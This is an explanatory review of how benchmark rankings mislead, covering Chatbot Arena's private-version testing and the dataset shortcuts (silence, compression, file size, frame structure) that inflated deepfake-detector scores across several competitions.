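Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the answer they prefer. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how likely each language model is to beat another. New prompts arrive every day, so developers have no fixed test to memorize.

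Developers could, however, test several versions of a model privately and publish the rating of only one. If they choose the highest rating, it can be partly luck, as a winning score in a large competition can be. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. To demonstrate the problem, they entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

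Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report the result inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' ratings were within each other's margins of error, and that any developer could test private versions if the site had capacity. It estimated that luck would add about 11 points to the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes, an advantage that would shrink toward zero with new votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that the simulation had mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best version.

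The operators' estimate is plausible. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about six points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points. Fresh votes remove this luck, as the operators say, and a fixed test set lacks that advantage. But the rating can still be inflated at launch, when it attracts the most attention. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that the operators' first public reply ignored the incentive to enter dozens of versions and publish only the best. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

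Developers can train specifically for the Arena even though it keeps collecting new votes. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different shares of Arena data and compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The 70% copy scored 65.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 66.5% for the copy with none. LMArena pointed out that another language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result does not show how much the model would have gained in the Arena's own ratings.

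This kind of training can produce a real improvement on new Arena prompts, so it is not leaderboard overfitting in the strict sense. But the rating can mislead people who take it as a measure of how well the model handles other work. Repeated prompts make it somewhat harder to tell real improvement from overfitting, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

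### Do small margins between winners mean anything?

Even without overfitting, the winner can depend on luck. The top five log losses in Facebook's challenge were within 0.01 of each other. Lu and Ebrahimi argue that removing a few fakes or blurring the clips slightly more could change the order, and call this way of ranking detectors unreliable.

Seferbekov beat WM to first prize by 0.00044 in average log loss, which amounts to a total of 4.4 over 10,000 clips. A detector that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 receives a penalty of 4.6 on that clip alone, so one confident mistake was enough to decide between first prize and second.

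To estimate the uncertainty roughly, suppose the difference between two detectors' penalties has a standard deviation of 0.3 across clips. The standard error of their average difference over 10,000 clips is then 0.003, about seven times Seferbekov's lead. The gap between first and fifth place would be about three standard errors, so it is less likely to be luck.

The teams' ranking depended on the quality of their detectors, but also on Facebook's decision to take half of the private clips from the internet. If each team's average score on each kind of clip had stayed the same, WM would have won with 51% of the clips made for the contest, and NtechLab would have won with 75%.

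Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many teams have nearly the same public score, small random differences on the private set can move them many places in the ranking. WM's rise from 37th to second is therefore not evidence that the teams above it had overfitted.

Blum and Hardt tested the margins between top entries in a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, which had 200 teams. They compared the first entry on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine, using 8,400 private items. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the first.

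## What did detectors learn from flaws in the datasets?

Leaderboard overfitting explains little of the drop, so the next possible cause to examine is the data. Real items usually come from a camera, a microphone or a website. Fakes also go through software that generates the new face or voice, pastes it into the original and saves the result. Any of these steps can change a file's length, volume or compression, and a network may learn to detect that change instead of the forgery.

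If the organizers prepared the hidden test set in the same way as the training data, testing on it cannot reveal such a shortcut and can even rank the worse detector higher. Suppose a quirk of preparation appears in 95% of the fakes and 5% of the real items in both sets. A detector that looks only for the quirk labels 95% of the hidden items correctly, so it beats one that finds real signs of forgery and labels 85% correctly.

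### Silence in the ASVspoof recordings

ASVspoof 2019 had one track for machine-made speech and another for replayed recordings. The machine-made speech came from text-to-speech programs and voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the real recordings in this track tended to have longer silences before and after the speech.

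A small network trained only on the length of the silence at the start of each recording had an equal error rate of 15.1% on the evaluation set, compared with 50% for guessing. On the development set, which competitors used for tuning, its error rate was 31.1%. The shortcut worked better on the unfamiliar fakes in the evaluation set than on the familiar ones in the development set because the evaluation set had more generators with telltale silences.

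To see whether full detectors used the silence too, the researchers trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, on the original recordings. Its error rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed the silence from the test audio. Trimming only the test audio exaggerates how much the network depends on the silence, because it also makes the test recordings unlike those the network trained on. But when the researchers trimmed the training audio as well, errors were still high. Three types of network, including the LSTM, had errors of 6% to 8% with the silence and 26% to 27% without it. Without the silence, they did worse than the network given only the length of the silence.

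Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* why silence helps distinguish some synthetic speech from real recordings. A recording includes the moments before and after someone speaks, whereas a text-to-speech program generates the words and usually adds no silence around them. Voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses, so the amount of silence helps little in distinguishing those fakes from real speech. The amount of silence also depends on who made the dataset. Speech from the generator Tacotron 2 had unusually little silence in ASVspoof 2019 but a normal amount in another collection.

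Some clues in the silence are legitimate. Real pauses contain breaths, background noise and the sound of lips meeting, which generators often reproduce badly. These clues might work on fakes from outside the dataset, but trimming the silence removes them too. The rise in error after trimming therefore probably overstates how much the detectors relied on length alone.

Newer speech networks have the same weakness. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a network that had learned general features of speech from ordinary recordings. When they trimmed silence from only the test audio, the equal error rate rose by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the layer.

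### Silence in the 1M-Deepfakes data

A similar flaw turned up in AV-Deepfake1M, the dataset that Cai and colleagues used for the first 1M-Deepfakes competition. Its makers took YouTube videos of celebrities and replaced, inserted or deleted individual words in the sound, the picture or both. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* that the fakes began with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, while the real clips began with sound. They suspect that the fakes' audio was slightly shorter than the video, which left a gap.

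Ranking the clips by the length of this silence gave an AUC of 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also submitted such a ranking, made without analyzing faces or words, to the competition's server. It scored an AUC of 0.984 on the official test set, whose labels the organizers had withheld.

They then ran three published detectors on the test clips with and without the opening silence. The table gives the AUC for clips whose sound and picture were either both real or both fake. FakeAVCeleb is an older dataset with the same flaw.

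| Detector | AV-Deepfake1M | After trimming | FakeAVCeleb | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence rule | 0.982 | 0.506 | 0.984 | 0.548 |
| RawNet2 (sound only) | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| MDS (sound and picture) | 0.992 | 0.549 | 0.904 | 0.738 |
| AVAD (sound and picture, trained on real clips only) | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.952 | 0.952 |

MDS is meant to detect mismatches between audio and video, but on AV-Deepfake1M it had learned little besides the silence. RawNet2's performance fell much less, so it must have used other cues in the audio, though some of these may also be shortcuts.

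A longer silence pointed to a real recording in ASVspoof's track for machine-made speech, but it points to a fake in AV-Deepfake1M. A rule learned from one dataset would therefore do worse than guessing on the other, since reversing the ranking turns an AUC of 0.982 into 0.018. A full detector also uses other evidence, so it might not fail so completely. But two detectors could each score almost perfectly on their own dataset by learning opposite rules about silence that have nothing to do with forgery.

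FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M have the opposite problem, because their fakes share the same opening silence. One detector that Smeu and colleagues trained on FakeAVCeleb had an AUC of 0.859 on AV-Deepfake1M, which looks like good generalization. After the silence was trimmed, the AUC fell to 0.666. A test on a second dataset can be misleading if both datasets have the same flaw.

### Did competition entries use the silence?

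Smeu and colleagues tested published detectors, not the winners of the 1M-Deepfakes competition, and nobody seems to have published results for the winners with the silence trimmed. The winning detectors could easily have relied on the silence without their designers knowing, since a network can learn to use it on its own.

For the 2025 competition, Cai, Chuchra and colleagues (2025) built the dataset *AV-Deepfake1M++*. They took the test clips from new sources, used different generators and added simulated padding to the start or end of some training clips. If they padded real and fake clips equally often, silence should be a weaker clue. The best team reached an AUC of 0.978, but that score alone does not show whether silence still helped its detector.

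ASVspoof provides more direct evidence. The 2021 competition included hidden subsets without silence, and the top-ranked systems did worse on them, according to Elabid and Arar. Their performance fell more on text-to-speech than on voice conversion, as one would expect if the systems had used the length of the silence.

One team caught its own entry using a shortcut. Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019) took part in the 2019 replay track, in which a fake is a recording of someone's voice played back to a speaker-recognition system. In *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, they report that their network had an error of 10.8% when it used the first four seconds of each recording, but only 6.0% when it used the last four. They examined recordings that the better version had classified confidently and found that the fakes tended to end with more silence,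 the reverse of the pattern in the other track. They then removed the end silence from the training data, the test data or both, with these equal error rates on the development set:

| | Tested with end silence | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with end silence | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Trained without it | 11.2% | 12.9% |

The 19.8% error is partly due to the network being unfamiliar with trimmed audio. A fairer estimate of its error without the shortcut is 12.9%, about twice the original error. On the organizers' evaluation set, the network's error was 5.8%, slightly lower than in development, so that test did not reveal the problem.

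### Compression, image size and video files

The image benchmark GenImage combines photographs with pictures from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, a format that discards some detail to save space, while the generated pictures are PNG files, which preserve every pixel. Each generator's pictures are also all one size, while the photographs vary in size. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found similar differences in compression in all six datasets they compared.

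When researchers compressed GenImage's generated pictures, detectors began to classify them as real. The detectors might have learned to associate JPEG compression with real pictures, or compression might have erased signs of generation. To test this, the researchers compressed real photographs from a collection of PNG files. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney classified 80% of the original files as real, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. Real photographs have no signs of generation to erase, so the detector must have been treating compression itself as evidence that a picture was real.

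Detectors also made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. Grommelt and colleagues therefore built a training set in which real and generated images had the same compression and similar sizes. This left 75,000 images instead of about 320,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another.

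Removing the shortcuts also lowered some scores. Detectors trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion scored about seven points lower on pictures from Wukong, a generator with the same output size, apparently because part of their earlier success had come from the size. The original benchmark had exaggerated how well detectors generalize between generators with matching output sizes, while the shortcuts in its training data made detectors worse on generators with different sizes.

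Two studies from 2026 found comparable flaws in video. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) divided the size of each file in the 1M-Deepfakes data by its duration. Fakes tended to take up more space per second, and this ratio alone gave an AUC of 0.912 on the validation set and 0.915 on the test set. The cause is unknown, though an extra round of encoding could explain it. Most detectors take only pictures and sound as input, so the flaw affects them only if its cause also left traces in the content. However, competitors had the test files and could have used file size directly.

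In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks of AI-generated video. A video file stores some frames in full and others as changes from nearby frames. Counting the frames of each type, without decoding any images, separated real from generated clips with an AUC of 0.999 on GenVidBench and between 0.84 and 0.997 on the other three. This worked because the real clips were usually much longer and often ran at a different frame rate.

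A detector's preprocessing can also create a shortcut. ReStraV, which measures how a video's content changes from frame to frame, repeats frames if a clip is very short or has a low frame rate. In GenVidBench, the generated clips typically had 16 frames at 10 frames per second, and the real ones had 250 frames at 30. When Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded everything at 8 frames per second, ReStraV repeated frames in real clips as well, and its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60.

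Facebook's data seem to lack the flaws found in AV-Deepfake1M. Smeu and colleagues found no silence shortcut in Facebook's data, and Astrid and Foteinopoulou found that file size identified fakes no better than guessing. Facebook's organizers chose which clips would get a synthetic voice without regard to whether the face was fake, so a synthetic voice didn't indicate a fake face. These shortcuts therefore can't explain why the winners did so badly on clips from the internet, although undiscovered ones might.

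### How to find and remove a shortcut

The easiest check is to measure how well a single irrelevant feature predicts the label. Astrid and Foteinopoulou recommend that anyone releasing a dataset first compare the duration, file size, resolution, frame rate and encoding of the real and fake items. If an irrelevant feature predicts the label well, a detector could use it as a shortcut. Trimming and similar interventions can show whether a detector does so.

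These checks work only for features that someone already suspects. Cakiroglu and colleagues propose a broader check that trains a classifier to distinguish two collections of real clips. Since neither contains fakes, the classifier can succeed only by detecting differences between the collections. With ReStraV's features, it separated GenVidBench's two real collections with an AUC of 0.59, almost the same as the 0.60 for separating real clips from generated ones after re-encoding. The check requires two labeled sources of real clips, which only one of the four benchmarks had.

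In another audit, *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on the output of general-purpose networks. On AIGVDBench, a video benchmark, their best classifier had an average AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialized detector. They argue that this small gap means the benchmark mostly rewards general understanding of video rather than skill at finding forgeries.

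The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because general-purpose features may also capture actual signs of generation. But the classifier may partly have learned to recognize the collection that supplied all of AIGVDBench's real clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues could distinguish that collection from other real collections by motion data alone, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.97.

Organizers can remove a known shortcut by processing real and fake items identically. SAFE's organizers applied the same idea to content. A stricter method passes each real item through a generator that reproduces it and uses the copy as the fake, so that the two match in content and format. Smeu and colleagues object that a detector trained on such pairs learns the traces of that one generator. It may then miss fakes from other generators and flag harmless edits, such as enlarging a photograph with AI.

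Detector builders can also make a shortcut unreliable during training. Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) did this in *DeepFake Doctor* by starting each training excerpt at a random point in the clip, so that it often missed the opening silence. They trained on FakeAVCeleb, leaving out one type of fake at a time for testing. Without random starts, one version of their detector had an average AUC of 0.904, which fell to 0.795 after trimming. With random starts, its average AUC was 0.872 and fell only to 0.864. A leaderboard based on the original clips would therefore have ranked the worse detector higher.

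Facebook's organizers tested for a shortcut that they expected some detectors to have learned. A detector trained on videos from a YouTube channel that publishes deepfakes might treat the channel's logo as a sign of a fake. To expose models that had overfitted to YouTube data, which Dolhansky and colleagues say the rules did not allow, the organizers added such a logo to some clips in the private test set, but only to genuine ones. A detector that had learned the logo would rate these clips as likely fakes and lose points.

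It is unclear whether the logo led any detectors to flag genuine clips as fake. A team that cropped its YouTube training videos to the faces would probably have avoided this error. Scoring the same genuine clips with and without the logo would have helped separate its effect from the many other reasons a detector can wrongly flag a clip.

### Training on real data only

Smeu and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by training without fakes. Their detector, AVH-Align, uses a network already trained to relate speech to lip movements. From 45,000 real clips, it learns to match each moment of sound to the right video frame rather than a neighboring one. It then gives a clip a high score if the sound and picture match badly. Because it never trains on fakes, it cannot learn that fakes begin with silence.

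Trimming made little difference to AVH-Align. Its AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.835 on AV-Deepfake1M and stayed at 0.946 on FakeAVCeleb. The researchers also used the same features to train a version on labeled real and fake clips. Its AUC on AV-Deepfake1M was 1.000 with the silence and 0.831 without it, so training on labeled fakes gave it no advantage over AVH-Align once the silence was removed. In every clip the researchers plotted, this version marked the first frame as fake.

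AVH-Align would nevertheless have done badly in the competition, because its AUC on the official test set was 0.852, far behind the silence rule's 0.984. Training on real data also doesn't guarantee a useful detector. Two earlier systems trained this way scored only 0.54 and 0.69 on AV-Deepfake1M.

The method does not rule out every shortcut either. AVH-Align sometimes gave high scores to unaltered parts of fake clips, because separating the sound from the picture and recombining them can put the two slightly out of step. That mismatch comes from how the dataset was prepared, and other people's fakes may not have it. AVH-Align would also have little to detect if a generator produced well-matched sound and picture.

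A detector that learns what is normal from one collection of real items may flag other real items as abnormal. The detector in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024), for example, scores pictures against a statistical model of real images, so it could in principle mistake an unusual file format for a sign of a fake. To check for this, its developers reported results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs, and found that the format did not affect their method.

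Differences between video collections may be harder to handle. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained detectors on real and generated clips and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the training benchmark's real clips as fake. On another collection, several detectors flagged at least 15% of the real clips, and in the worst case all of them. Resetting the thresholds using real clips from the new collection brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer fakes.

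## Have later competitions rewarded detectors that work on unseen fakes?

Even a dataset without shortcuts does not prepare a detector for generators and post-processing missing from it. Since Facebook's challenge, organizers have tried to test how detectors handle unfamiliar material by withholding some kinds until the final scoring. Several contests favored detectors that handled new material well, sometimes over rivals with better public scores. But the withheld material was not always new to the entrants, and some final rankings still counted material on which teams had received feedback.

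### Video from held-back generators

SAFE's video contest, held alongside the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, drew more than 600 submissions in 90 days. Entrants submitted code and never saw the clips. The final set had 1,300 fake clips from 13 generators and 1,064 real clips from 21 sources, including vlogs, lectures and wildlife cameras. To prevent detectors from identifying fakes by their subject matter, the organizers took a frame and a description from each of 100 real videos and had ten of the generators each make a clip from every frame and its description.

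During the contest, the leaderboard covered six of the generators and about half of the real sources. It showed a separate score for each source but didn't name the source, so a team could see that its detector did badly on one generator but not which one. The other seven generators counted only in the final scoring.

The top teams' mean AUC was 0.94 on the six public generators and 0.84 on the seven held-back ones, according to Trapeznikov and colleagues. These averages are rough because they cover so few generators. AUC on the held-back generators ranged from 0.75 for PhysicalAI, which simulates physical scenes, to 0.98 for Runway Gen-4 Turbo, higher than on any public generator.

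The organizers blame some of the low scores on unusual material, but this explains only a small part of the fall. PhysicalAI's clips look like computer graphics, and another held-back generator, Hunyuan-Avatar, animates people to match a soundtrack. Yet the mean AUC was still only 0.86 on the four held-back generators that worked from the same frames and descriptions as the public ones. Leaderboard overfitting may have contributed, since teams had feedback on each public generator, but there is no sign of it in the real footage, where the mean AUC was 0.89 on both the public and the held-back sources.

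That average hides one serious failure. ISPL-Realynx, a team from Politecnico di Milano, had an overall AUC of 0.92 but only 0.49 on dashcam footage, so its detector was no better than chance at telling real dashcam clips from fakes. Another team, DASH, reached 0.95 on the same footage. The dashcam clips ran at 10 frames per second in an older video format, while most of the other real clips ran at 25 to 30 in a newer one. ISPL-Realynx's detector may have reacted to the format or to the road scenes, but the published results don't show which.

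Because the final set contained the public one, nearly half of its generated clips came from generators that teams had already received feedback on. GRIP-UNINA, from the University of Naples, won with a balanced accuracy of 0.86, one point ahead of ISPL-Realynx. It is unclear which team would have won on held-back material alone, because ISPL-Realynx had a higher mean AUC on held-back generators (0.91 against 0.89), while GRIP-UNINA had a higher mean AUC on held-back real footage (0.95 against 0.90).

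In SAFE's second task, the organizers applied 14 common kinds of post-processing to the same 162 clips, about half of them fake. The top teams' mean AUC was 0.88 on the unaltered clips, 0.77 after H.264 recompression, and 0.62 when the organizers played the clips on a screen and re-filmed them with a webcam. No top team did better than 0.67 on the re-filmed clips. The underlying clips were the same, so new generators or subjects cannot explain the drop. The organizers had expected re-filming to make fakes look real, but it also led detectors to flag more real clips as fake.

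### New forgeries and new image damage

The NTIRE 2026 contest on deepfake images added new kinds of material at each stage. The 1,000 training images contained fakes from one face-swapping method. A small validation set added a second method, the public test set a third and the private test set a fourth. The organizers also damaged the images, for example with blur, noise and compression. They added new kinds of damage in later stages, including two that appeared only in the private test set.

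AntInternational had the best AUC on the public set, 0.923, but fell to 0.869 and third place on the private one. ShallowReal won, with an AUC that barely changed, from 0.922 to 0.917. Each set had 500 real and 500 fake images, which gives an AUC around 0.9 a standard error of about 0.01. The two teams were therefore effectively tied on the public set, but AntInternational's drop of 0.054 is too large to be chance.

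Hopf and colleagues re-tested seven teams, and all of them did worse on the private set, by 0.005 to 0.080. Leaderboard overfitting is an unlikely cause, since each team could submit only once to the public test. The new forgery method and the new damage are the most likely causes, but the results do not show how much each contributed.

AntInternational may have fallen further than ShallowReal because of how it trained its detector. The team had deliberately damaged its training images, for instance by turning them gray, adding salt-and-pepper noise and overlaying text. The public test set added grayscale images, salt-and-pepper noise and overlays to the kinds of damage entrants had already seen. The private set kept these and added two more kinds, which the team may not have prepared for.

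#### Were the held-back generators really unseen?

The other NTIRE contest covered AI-generated images of all kinds, from 42 generators. The training set used 20 open-source generators. The organizers reserved commercial generators, such as Google's Nano Banana, and most of the best open-source ones for the validation and test sets. They also applied one to five distortions in a row to half of the test images. They ranked detectors by mean AUC on the distorted images in two test sets, one open and one hidden.

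On distorted images, the winner, an Ant Group team called MICV, had an AUC of 0.974 on the open set and 0.971 on the hidden set. Ant International came second with almost identical scores, and third place was far behind, averaging 0.925. On undistorted images, the top two both averaged above 0.997.

Such stability may not reflect good generalization, for two reasons. First, the hidden set was apparently no harder than the open one, since the other seven teams in the published results all did slightly better on the hidden set. Second, a team's own training data could include images from generators that the organizers had left out of theirs. MICV bought images from commercial generators, including Nano Banana Pro and Seedream, and both MICV and Ant International trained on images from Qwen-Image, one of the reserved open-source generators. The third-placed team, TeleAI-TeleGuard, inspected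 the validation images and added three kinds of distortion to its training to match them better.

Anyone running a detector in practice should keep its training data current in this way. The results in Gushchin and colleagues therefore show that a well-funded team can cover most of today's generators, but not how well its detector would work on a generator released next month.

ShallowReal also entered this contest and came ninth. Its AUC was 0.995 on undistorted images but 0.834 on distorted ones, the largest drop among the nine teams here. In the deepfake contest, its performance had dropped least between test sets. The team may have entered a different detector this time, but its earlier result was evidently a poor guide to how it would handle another collection of images and distortions.

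### Different leaders on invented and real documents

DeepID tested detectors on two collections. The first, FantasyID, consists of identity cards that the organizers printed and scanned, with invented personal details and faces from public datasets. The second contained about 20,000 images of real identity documents from the verification company PXL Vision, some of which the organizers had altered. Entrants received only FantasyID cards for training, but the leaderboard also showed scores on the second collection.

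The final score was 0.3 times the F1 score on invented cards plus 0.7 times the F1 score on real documents. Six of the 26 teams beat the baseline, an existing forgery detector called TruFor. The table lists the top four teams, as reported by Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*.

| Team | Invented cards | Real documents | Final score |
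|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| TruFor (baseline) | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

UAM-Biometrics did best on real documents but finished fourth because it did worse than the baseline on invented cards. Invented cards had a weight of 0.3 in the ranking. At 0.2, Incode would have won, and at 0.1, UAM-Biometrics would have. The ranking would have misled a bank choosing a detector for its customers' passports, because the bank doesn't need a detector that works on invented cards.

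Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold of 0.5. Korshunov and colleagues found that every leading detector except Sunlight's needed a different threshold to do well on the invented cards, so UAM-Biometrics may have ranked those cards better than its F1 score suggests.

The training data also had a flaw like the one in GenImage, because the genuine cards had lighter JPEG compression than the forged ones. Sunlight noticed this and recompressed its training images at random levels. Incode had an advantage on real documents because it had already trained its models on about 100,000 images of identity documents. No team did better than guessing on one group of real documents, in which the organizers had altered a single line of text with a specially adapted generator.

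### Contests in which some teams make the fakes

A few competitions get new fakes from the entrants. Some teams make fakes meant to look good and pass as real, and others try to detect them.

*DFGC 2021* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with six one-week rounds that alternated between creation and detection. In a creation round, each team submitted 1,000 face-swapped images of people in Celeb-DF, a public dataset. In a detection round, teams submitted code, which the organizers tested on every set of fakes from the previous round. The detection score was the mean AUC over those sets. The creation score combined image quality, likeness and how badly the detectors did.

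| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection submissions | 208 | 361 | 1,050 |
| Best detector's AUC | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Median detector's AUC | About 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The median score fell in each round as the fakes got harder to detect, but the best detector's score recovered in the third, helped by the contest's rules. The fakes stayed the same throughout a detection round, and a team could submit ten times a day and see its score each time. The final ranking used those same scores, with no private test set. Peng and colleagues concluded that good detection is possible when a team can infer or probe what the other side is doing. The contest rewarded fast adaptation to a known set of opponents, which is useful but different from working on unseen fakes.

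The organizers then ran the final detectors on other datasets. The best AUC was 0.682 on clips made for Facebook's challenge and 0.732 on FaceForensics++, an older dataset. A detector's contest score was barely correlated with its score on either dataset (0.065 and 0.189), partly because the rules allowed training only on Celeb-DF and on fakes derived from it.

#### The Facebook winners on other people's fakes

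Peng and colleagues also tested the two best models from Facebook's challenge, which had trained on far more data. The table gives the models' AUC on four datasets.

| Model | Facebook's made clips | Facebook's found clips | Celeb-DF | DFGC 2021 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.984 | 0.717 | 0.904 | 0.682 |
| WM | 0.985 | 0.724 | 0.950 | 0.696 |

The models did well on Celeb-DF, although other researchers had made it with other people's faces. This is real generalization, but the fakes were similar, because Celeb-DF was made with a modified face-swapping autoencoder, the same basic method that Facebook used for most of its own fakes.

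Unfamiliar real footage may have made Facebook's found clips harder. The results on the DFGC fakes are more informative because the contest took its real images from Celeb-DF's test set. The real material was therefore much the same in the last two columns, so the fall of more than 20 points must come mainly from the new fakes. Most of these used newer face-swapping methods, and many contestants had designed theirs specifically to deceive detectors.

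#### Practice material, new faces and clips from apps

The second DFGC contest used video and came closer to separating the causes of a fall in score. Peng, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *DFGC 2022*, describe three test sets:

- The public set contained face swaps from 35 creation entries, showing 20 paid actors. Teams could submit results twice a day.
- The first private set contained face swaps from the same 35 entries, showing 20 other actors.
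- The second private set contained 895 real and fake clips from face-swapping apps and YouTube, mostly film and television scenes.

Teams could not train on the contest's own data. Eight finalists submitted their code, and the organizers ranked them by AUC on the two private sets combined.

| Final place | Team | Public set | New actors | Apps and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HanChen | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.896 |
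| 2 | OPDAI | 0.930 | 0.884 | 0.851 |
| 3 | guanjz | 0.948 | 0.911 | 0.746 |
| 4 | jiachenlei | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.874 |
| 5 | wany | 0.908 | 0.855 | 0.841 |
| 6 | leobryan | 0.957 | 0.864 | 0.813 |
| 7 | xwj | 0.962 | 0.918 | 0.721 |
| 8 | walk_at_zoo | 0.960 | 0.931 | 0.451 |

The three finalists with the best public scores finished in the last three places. On average, the eight detectors had an AUC of 0.935 on the public set, 0.894 on new actors and 0.774 on clips from apps and YouTube. The first drop, of about 0.04, includes the effects of new faces, chance and any leaderboard overfitting. The further drop of 0.12 comes from a different kind of material. As in Facebook's challenge, distribution shift mattered much more than overfitting the leaderboard.

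The last-placed team had the best detector for new actors, but it flagged 83% of the real clips from apps and YouTube as fake. The fourth-placed team had the lowest public score of the eight, but its detector did equally well on all three sets.

To enforce the rules, the organizers watched the top three teams retrain their models three times. Each team's best retrained model scored within 0.02 of its public leaderboard score, so picking the luckiest of many training runs probably added no more than about 0.02 to these teams' scores.

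The creation teams could earn up to 25 points from human raters and up to 10 for evading the three best detectors. In the last round, those detectors' average score for two entries was just below 0.5, meaning they rated the clips as slightly more likely real than fake.

#### ImageCLEF's contest without training data

ImageCLEF, a long-running series of research contests, held its first deepfake task in 2026, with separate tracks for audio and images. Teams made fakes of specified people in March and detected them in April and May. Entrants could use any public dataset, but the organizers supplied no training data for detection, to discourage entrants from building detectors that learn the traces of particular generators.

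A creation entry's score was its quality multiplied by its success at evading detectors, so a fake that fooled every detector but looked nothing like the person earned nothing. The published scores imply that evading other teams' detectors counted for 70% of the evasion score and evading the organizers' detectors for 30%. They also imply that the detection score gave 40% of its weight to participants' fakes, 10% to the organizers' fakes, and 50% to two sets of real items, so a detector that labeled everything real would have scored 0.50.

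Team Go-To-Germany won the audio detection track with a score of 0.952. Its detector caught 97% of the organizers' fakes and all of the participants', and correctly identified 100% of one set of real recordings and 89% of the other. The detector, described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), combined several networks that had learned general features of speech from unlabeled recordings. The team also made the audio fakes that were hardest to detect. If the organizers tested each detector only on other teams' fakes, as their description suggests, the winning detector was not tested on these.

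Fake images were much harder to detect. The best score was 0.710, and ten of the 22 entries scored below 0.55. Go-To-Germany, which came second, caught 99% of the organizers' fakes but recognized only 43% of one set of real pictures and 57% of the other as real. Without labeled examples from the contest, teams had no good way to set a threshold, and many detectors classified nearly everything as real or nearly everything as fake.

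#### NIST's evaluation of text

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a similar contest for text in April 2024. Some teams had language models summarize groups of news articles, and others tried to tell those summaries from human ones. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, scored the detectors by AUC and by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a detector's score and the right answer (1 for machine-written text and 0 for human text). They calculated the Brier score separately for each kind of text, which exposes a detector that gives everything a score near zero.

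Some generators fooled most of the detectors, and some detectors caught nearly all of the generators. In the first round, each generator had only ten summaries, so the result for any one pairing of generator and detector is imprecise.

Iyer and colleagues also found that detectors improved over three rounds, but the number of detection teams fell from 11 to eight and then to six. If the weaker teams were more likely to drop out, the average would have risen without any detector getting better. The contest also covered only text written wholly by people or wholly by machines, leaving out the common case of a person editing a machine's draft.

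NIST scheduled two contests for October 2026, a second one on text and one on image watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a picture as AI-generated. It plans others for images and audio.

### Which detectors win now

The winners of Facebook's challenge mostly used EfficientNet, and so did the winner of DFGC 2021. The best recent entries mostly start from much larger networks already trained for general image analysis. The most common are DINOv2 and DINOv3, which Meta trained on huge collections of unlabeled images. The top four teams in NTIRE's deepfake contest each used one of them, as did the top two in its contest on generated images.

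This could plausibly help with unseen fakes because a network that already represents textures, shapes and lighting needs less adjustment to become a detector, so it may pick up fewer quirks of the generators in its training data. ShallowReal adjusted the network least, leaving the original DINOv3 weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. But leaving the original weights unchanged isn't essential, since Ant International adjusted every weight in its two DINOv3 models and came second in the contest on generated images.

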